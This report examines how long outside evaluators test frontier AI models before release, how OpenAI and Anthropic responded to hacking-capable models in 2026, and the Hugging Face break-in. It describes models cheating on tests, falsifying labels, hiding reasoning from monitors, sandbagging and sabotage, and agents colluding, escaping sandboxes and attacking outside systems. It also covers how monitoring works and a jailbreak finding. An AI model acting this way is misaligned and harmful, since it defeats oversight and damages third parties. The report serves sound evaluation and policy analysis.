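Outside evaluators of AI models also work to a deadline, usually the release date, but the developer sets that deadline and decides when the evaluators can start. The public learns about these tests from a sentence or two in a system card, from evaluators' own reports and from testers who talk to journalists.

### The Financial Times report

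The best-known claim that testing time has declined comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which compared six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for OpenAI's newer models. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to City AM. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested its models for risks such as help with making biological weapons. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

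### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

Published dates offer a partial check on these accounts. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them up to April 2026. The compiler researched it using an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then checked and corrected some entries. The compiler refers readers who need verified information to the original documents. At least two entries match other accounts. METR confirms that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put UK AISI's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a week or less.

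The table below uses the compilation for every model up to GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from METR (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash marks a detail that these sources don't give.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access began | Time spent testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began 7 months before release | – | – |
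| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | – | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks before | Early March to late June | Several snapshots |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | 9 days before | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly within a week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before | Up to 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
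| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 3 weeks | – |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | 4 weeks before | 3 weeks | First checkpoint arrived July 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days before | A week or less | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | November 4 | 2 weeks | First checkpoint arrived November 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days before | 8 days | – |
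| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo | 12 days before | No formal assessment | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 (preview) | METR | – | – | Final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Apollo | – | 3 days | Near-final version |

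The table leaves out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and Google's 2026 Gemini models, so it mostly covers OpenAI's models and Anthropic's earlier ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of those 20 days. It spent eight days on Opus 4.5, of which six were working days (30%). METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 working days (75%).

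GPT-5 is the only model since GPT-4o whose stated dates could satisfy the guideline. METR first got access exactly 20 business days before the release, but it is unclear whether it kept that access until the release.

Differences in wording can also make the same testing period seem longer or shorter. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it had "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

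### Have the windows become shorter?

Outside evaluators have had much less time to test recent models before release than they had with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Outside experts had about ten weeks with GPT-4o, while Apollo had three days with Astra. Most of this drop had happened by September 2024, when METR got six days with o1-preview. Since then, published testing periods have ranged from three days to three weeks, with no steady trend.

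Following the same evaluator and developer over time gives a fairer comparison. METR first had six days with OpenAI's models, then about a week, then three weeks for both o3 and GPT-5, and then two weeks. UK AISI first had a week or less with Anthropic's models, then eight days, and then three working days. OpenAI therefore gave METR more time in the months after the Financial Times report than before it. The evidence of a recent decline is stronger for Anthropic, which the report was not about, but it depends on a single model.

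GPT-4 is also a poor baseline. The seven months in the table run from the day OpenAI began recruiting experts, and nobody has published how long each of them had the model. Those experts explored what GPT-4 could do and tried to make it misbehave (red-teaming), whereas METR measures performance on a fixed set of tasks. Comparing only days also leaves out how many people were involved. According to OpenAI, 65 red-teamers worked on the final candidates for GPT-4o in one phase of testing.

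Outside evaluators tested many other models, but nobody disclosed how long the tests lasted. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists everything OpenAI supplied, down to a setup guide, but not how long METR had the model. These omissions could bias the record in either direction, because developers have a reason to mention long testing periods, while evaluators who want to warn readers about rushed results have a reason to mention short ones.

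Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about 18 weeks. An evaluator that spent four weeks on each would have been busy for 12 of those weeks. Testing three OpenAI models as thoroughly in the same period would have brought the total to 24 weeks of work, which would have required a second team. Even if developers always allowed 20 business days, some evaluators would need to hire more staff to use them.

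Short testing windows can also matter less when models are released more often. Four five-day tests take as much work as one 20-day test, and if each model is only slightly different from the last, much of what evaluators learn in the first test still applies in the fourth. But if a model has changed a great deal, they have to start again with five days instead of 20.

Published testing periods don't seem to get longer when a model is a bigger advance. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was, judging by its name, a variation on GPT-5. Apollo had three days with Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking, even though OpenAI had delayed Astra in August. METR and Apollo run different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it is typical, though, test coverage falls as models become more dangerous, even when the number of days stays the same.

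However, Apollo was one of several outside testers of Astra. OpenAI also had results from UK AISI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Irregular and four private red-teaming organisations. The total amount of outside testing may therefore have grown while each evaluator still had little time.

### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on schedule on February 5, but Apollo has indicated that it had less than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release for testing. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this decision in its system card.

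Apollo made a different choice with Astra seven months later. It ran the model in six simulated settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage, and OpenAI published the results. In a task that simulated research on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about whether it reliably behaves as its developers intend, because the testing window was limited and the model frequently remarked that it was being tested.

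A refusal leaves no number to misread, but people may quote Astra's 17 in 10,000 without the warning. Astra's numbers are still useful because later testers can try to reproduce them, and Apollo did find some deception. When a person asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims.

### What evaluators cannot do in a few days

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can give an evaluator, one of which is access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also retrain the model on their own data or see the probability it assigned to each word. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

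Another is information about the training data, the company's own test results, the safeguards and the way customers will use the model. At a minimum, a company might only answer yes or no to a question. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The last is time. The paper combines all three into levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
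|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Most of the recent windows would fail the time requirement for even the lowest level.

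According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can try basic prompts and run existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), which is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses. They generally lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They also can't build custom scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A model may then score badly because the evaluators did not set it up well, and they may underestimate how dangerous it is.

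UK AISI completed four short tests of whether Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but did not complete the longer tests, in which the model would act over many steps. It noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In one of the short tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its private reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this much control over its reasoning might be able to hide a plan from anyone reading it. UK AISI therefore knew that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitors, but not how well they would work in practice.

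More information is of little use to evaluators who have no time to read it. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, an evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities needs fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer. But some hidden flaws are hard to find from the outside even with extra time, so Charnock and colleagues don't regard information, access and time as interchangeable.

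### Rate limits and rare behaviour

The number of days can overstate how much testing evaluators can do. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers. The developer limits the number of requests through that connection, so researchers soon reach the cap and cannot run large tests before the release.

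Apollo's results for Astra show why the number of runs matters. The model falsified labels in 0.17% of runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983^100). With 1,000 runs, the chance would have been about 18%. Apollo could do 10,000 because OpenAI gave it high-volume access for two of the three days. It might have found less in a longer window with a strict rate limit.

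Evaluators can easily find a behaviour in an afternoon if it occurs in 36% of runs, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. They need more runs to find rarer misbehaviour, so a model that is safer on average can need more testing.

### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

More runs don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's own tests may have been harder to recognise. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation and, by its own count, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but real work is a good source of realistic tests, and outside evaluators rarely have real work to use.

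Cheating caused a different problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test software or used forbidden shortcuts. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

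| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had given it the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, which is better access than many evaluators get. METR still had to rely on the long-term trend and on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It suspected that the wording of the tasks affected how much the model cheated. Testing this would require rewriting the tasks and running them again, the kind of work that Charnock and colleagues say short windows prevent.

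New tests can also be expensive, and an extra month before release would not help an evaluator that cannot afford them. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to make a popular hacking benchmark harder by requiring models to find serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

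### Finding a flaw and checking the repair

A short test can find a serious problem. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

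Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, although it acknowledged that the repair might have worked. UK AISI needed time for a second round of testing, because twenty days at the beginning would not have shown whether a later repair worked. A developer could reserve a few days for this at the end of any testing window, after it has finished changing the safeguards.

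### Access depends on the developer

Evaluators have little power to demand such changes. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this led to short testing windows, restricted access and expensive benchmarks.

This dependence also affects what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that OpenAI checked the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential information and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But METR noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on secret information, and it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still considered the arrangement a large step forward, and it probably is one compared with no outside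 testing.

### How developers defend short windows

One defence of short testing periods is that testing starts before the model is finished. Red-teamers used several versions of GPT-4o from early March, and METR, UK AISI and SecureBio have all worked on early checkpoints of other models. This gives evaluators more time without delaying the release, but the released model may behave differently from the one they tested. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a 20-day window has the same drawback, because the developer may change the model during it. Early checkpoints are probably a fair guide to what the released model knows about viruses, but they are a poor guide to any safeguards the developer rewrites in the final week.

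Another defence is that developers test continuously themselves, with resources no outside evaluator could match in three days. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI's testers could also see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies they were trying to defeat.

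Outsiders can still find behaviour that a developer's tests miss, as UK AISI did in a few days of testing Astra. OpenAI had planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of difficult hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. UK AISI ran a similar test, in which the model was stuck on a simulated hacking exercise and seemed to have internet access by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and its actions included trying to slip malicious code into outside software projects. When UK AISI made the rules more explicit, this fell to 2 of 500. The model often suspected that the setting was simulated, so UK AISI could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

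Developers can also argue that many releases are small changes to models that evaluators already know. Charnock and colleagues accept that such updates need less access, though not less time. The argument is reasonable for a minor version but much weaker for Astra. When UK AISI tested Astra on maths problems without written reasoning, its time horizon, measured by how long the problems take people, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

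Longer testing periods also have drawbacks, since staff have to supervise the evaluators and customers have to wait for a useful product. In June 2026, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. A limited release offers a compromise, since outsiders can look for problems for a few more weeks while some customers already have the model.

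### Whether release is still the right deadline

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks the debate about testing windows is wrong to focus on the release date. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, according to Axios. He expects a capable model with bad intentions would do damage before then, during training or the company's own tests.

Hobbhahn's organisation had been moving towards this view for some time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, for which testing before sale makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. An AI model that can break into computers may harm people who have never used it, even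 while it is still inside the company.

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A longer window before public release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

But Hobbhahn's argument applies mainly to harm that a model causes on its own. Most criminals cannot use a model to plan an attack until it is released. The jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 mattered because OpenAI was about to offer the model to the public. Tests before release are still worth running to reduce the risk of misuse, and the case for giving evaluators more than three days still holds.

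Deciding how long a developer should wait is harder because a model can pose risks inside the company as well as after public release. Holding a finished model back for another month gives evaluators longer to find jailbreaks, but the developer's own staff may be using it in the meantime. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models also leaves society less able to understand and respond to what AI can do, and concentrates power in the companies. As a compromise, it suggests giving selected outside researchers, policymakers or businesses access before everyone else.

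Outside testers would also need to see more than the model itself. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had caught it doing so. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

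## What AI developers did when models crossed danger thresholds in 2026

Outside evaluators can warn a developer about a dangerous model, but the developer decides whether to sell it and whether to keep training it. In 2026, the leading AI companies had to make these decisions about models that could break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case, although most of the documents come from OpenAI.

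### What OpenAI had promised to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

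For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI adopted this version in April 2025, it had defined the Critical threshold but had not yet written the standard it would have to meet to resume work. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

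### What OpenAI paused

The first pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, to train the latest models it planned to release.

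On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules but let the rest continue. Eleven days later, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

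OpenAI described these measures in enough detail to separate most of what followed the break-in from what followed the warning about Astra:

| | After the July break-in | After the August 7 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Research runs with code or internet access, and two weeks of reinforcement learning | Astra work that fell short of the new security rules |
| Monitoring | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Every use of Astra with tools |
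| Security | Stronger isolation of untrusted code | The strictest controls for Astra and all hacking-related work |

None of this was a complete halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next model was still due soon and the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in Yicai, a Chinese business outlet.

OpenAI can argue that it kept to its framework. On August 7 it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and when it reached that conclusion on September 1, it had the new safeguards in place. But a more cautious company could have stopped all of Astra's development at the first warning, since the framework calls for extreme caution even with models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical.

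### How the new monitoring works

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole course of the task for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

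People get involved at the last stage, after the system finds something worrying. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the finding. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule is well designed for a busy period because running out of time at OpenAI leads to a pause, whereas approaching deadlines at the FDA led to a rush of approvals. Having too many alerts to check should therefore lead staff to stop more work, as long as they are willing to interrupt their colleagues.

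The rule is also slow. Its two half-hours could add up to an hour between the first finding and a pause, a long time if a model is attacking a computer network. OpenAI gave customers a similar system that stops suspicious activity automatically.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. Automated monitoring therefore grows with the use of the model, but the teams who test the model and answer alerts grow only when someone hires more people. Monitoring is also an obvious thing to cut when computing power is short, because it uses so much.

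### What OpenAI learned in 27 days

On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. By then the company had strong evidence that the model was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

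Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when their browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The evidence that OpenAI could contain these abilities was weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this large improvement is to be expected, because OpenAI designed the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once with Astra (1 − 0.915^10) and over 99% with Sol. OpenAI also has other defences, such as software that blocks dangerous requests.

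Astra also seemed better at staying within its instructions. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' past coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its commands. In the hacking exercises with a forbidden target, which OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards went after the target in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI reported 48% for Sol in its launch post, in what appears to be the same comparison.

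The zero was less reassuring than it looked, because such results depend on the setting. Astra did sometimes go beyond the exercise in UK AISI's similar test. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, an explanation that would have been more useful to customers before the release. OpenAI also said that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

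### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

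Like UK AISI, OpenAI found that Astra had much more control over its written reasoning. Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI concluded that such control "reduces the trustworthiness" of written reasoning as a way to detect misbehaviour, according to Transformer. Transformer also reports that Astra seems more likely to hide incriminating reasoning when it suspects that someone is watching.

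Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers asked the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed coded messages in ordinary text, and Astra violated fewer restrictions than Sol overall. Monitoring also doesn't depend entirely on written reasoning, because the first detectors inspect the model's internal activity and the later ones can monitor its actions.

OpenAI was monitoring many more runs than in June, so it had probably become better at catching models that misbehaved openly. But it may have become worse at catching deliberate, well-hidden sabotage, because its monitors had less information about each run.

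In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said its specialists in hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle these subjects. As with Facebook's Civic Integrity team, moving people around does not necessarily reduce the amount of work they do, but it can leave nobody with a view of the whole problem.

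Several senior safety people had also recently left, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### Limiting who can use a dangerous model

A developer can also release a dangerous model to a few customers first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially offered Astra to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. But OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT users would get access within days.

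OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking features more tightly, giving them to a small group of testers first. It planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it also has a strong commercial reason to widen access.

Two other models had limited releases earlier in the year:

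| Model | Who set the limit | Early access | Time until wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Selected organisations | About two months, for a safer version |
| GPT-5.6, June | US government, by request | Customers the government had approved | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Businesses, with advanced hacking features for testers only | Days for the general version |

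Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let them use it to secure their software. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic launched a version for general use that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

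The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. It also reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) confirmed that customers needed government clearance.

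OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High in hacking, so the government intervened at a lower danger level than the one at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. But OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9, only 13 days after the restricted preview started on June 26 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

Restricted releases give defenders a head start against criminals, but they don't prevent harm during a company's own tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests in which they accidentally had internet access.

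### How the companies changed their promises

Both companies had previously made stronger promises. OpenAI had once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its 2025 framework dropped that category and allowed it to release more dangerous models if it had adequate safeguards. Safety experts were divided, with some praising the clearer risk categories and the attention to new dangers, such as models that evade their safeguards.

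The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra.

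In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops for a year, a less careful one may build the most capable model in the world.

However, every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, each has the best excuse to continue when the race is closest, which is also when a pause may be most needed. OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above those of one careless rival. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

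The events of August 2026 tested the argument only slightly. Anthropic had just published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training on its own, and it still released Astra 16 days after that. OpenAI was under commercial pressure, since its second-quarter revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to Liu. A short, partial pause was evidently possible under that pressure, but Anthropic's argument was about longer ones.

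OpenAI was also replacing much of its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Less than three months earlier, in May 2026, the company had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the document dated from 2023, when a Critical model was only a theoretical possibility.

OpenAI's old framework needed revision because it focused on thresholds and release, while some of the danger now came from training and testing. The changes OpenAI announced in August were stricter than its previous practice. But on August 18 it had not finished the update it had expected to make before any model became Critical. If a company writes its standard while a model is awaiting approval, it can choose a standard that the model will pass.

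### Whether capability or the break-in drove the changes

OpenAI says its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The timing of the limits on customers supports this, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and the government asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6 before the July break-in. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because of Astra's test results, not because of an attack by Astra.

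Inside OpenAI, oversight grew mainly after something had gone wrong. In February, the company released its first model rated High for hacking, but five months later it still did not monitor all the training and tests in which such models used tools. Its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards it already used for customers, but had not applied to its own research, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

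In July, OpenAI suspended internal use of another model, which worked for long periods on open-ended problems, including mathematics. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), monitored use had revealed misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company wrote new tests based on these failures before restoring limited access.

The August safeguards were soon under strain. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. Four weeks later, it paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also linked the pause to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment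 on September 20, and reported that the mechanism for stopping the model had failed. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

On September 28, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The delay was commercially awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. This is the best evidence that the company's own tests could stop a release, although the recent incidents had also made releasing a flawed model more embarrassing than usual.

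Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and thought developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort but suspected more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, employees have some power over the pace of development even when regulators have little.

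OpenAI nevertheless left itself to judge when to resume training, promising in September to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University praised the decision on GPT-6.1 but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

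Some internet users whom Liu quoted were more cynical about the August pause. They wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

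## How OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents were detected, reported and investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and people outside OpenAI were the first to notice. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 without knowing whose they were. OpenAI worked out a week later that they were its own. By then, its staff had been seeing warning signs for almost two months.

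### From the first message to the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access, and switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

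The trouble had begun in training runs two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store on May 12, although they were supposed to work separately. Others found the note and added their own. On May 26, some agents used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent leaving notes and using the store to reach the internet.

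On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store and put it out of service. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the flaw and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, then restarted the hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board and did not see the significance of agents communicating with each other.

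By the end of July 8, the agents were online again and had a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they first extracted data from its production systems on July 11.

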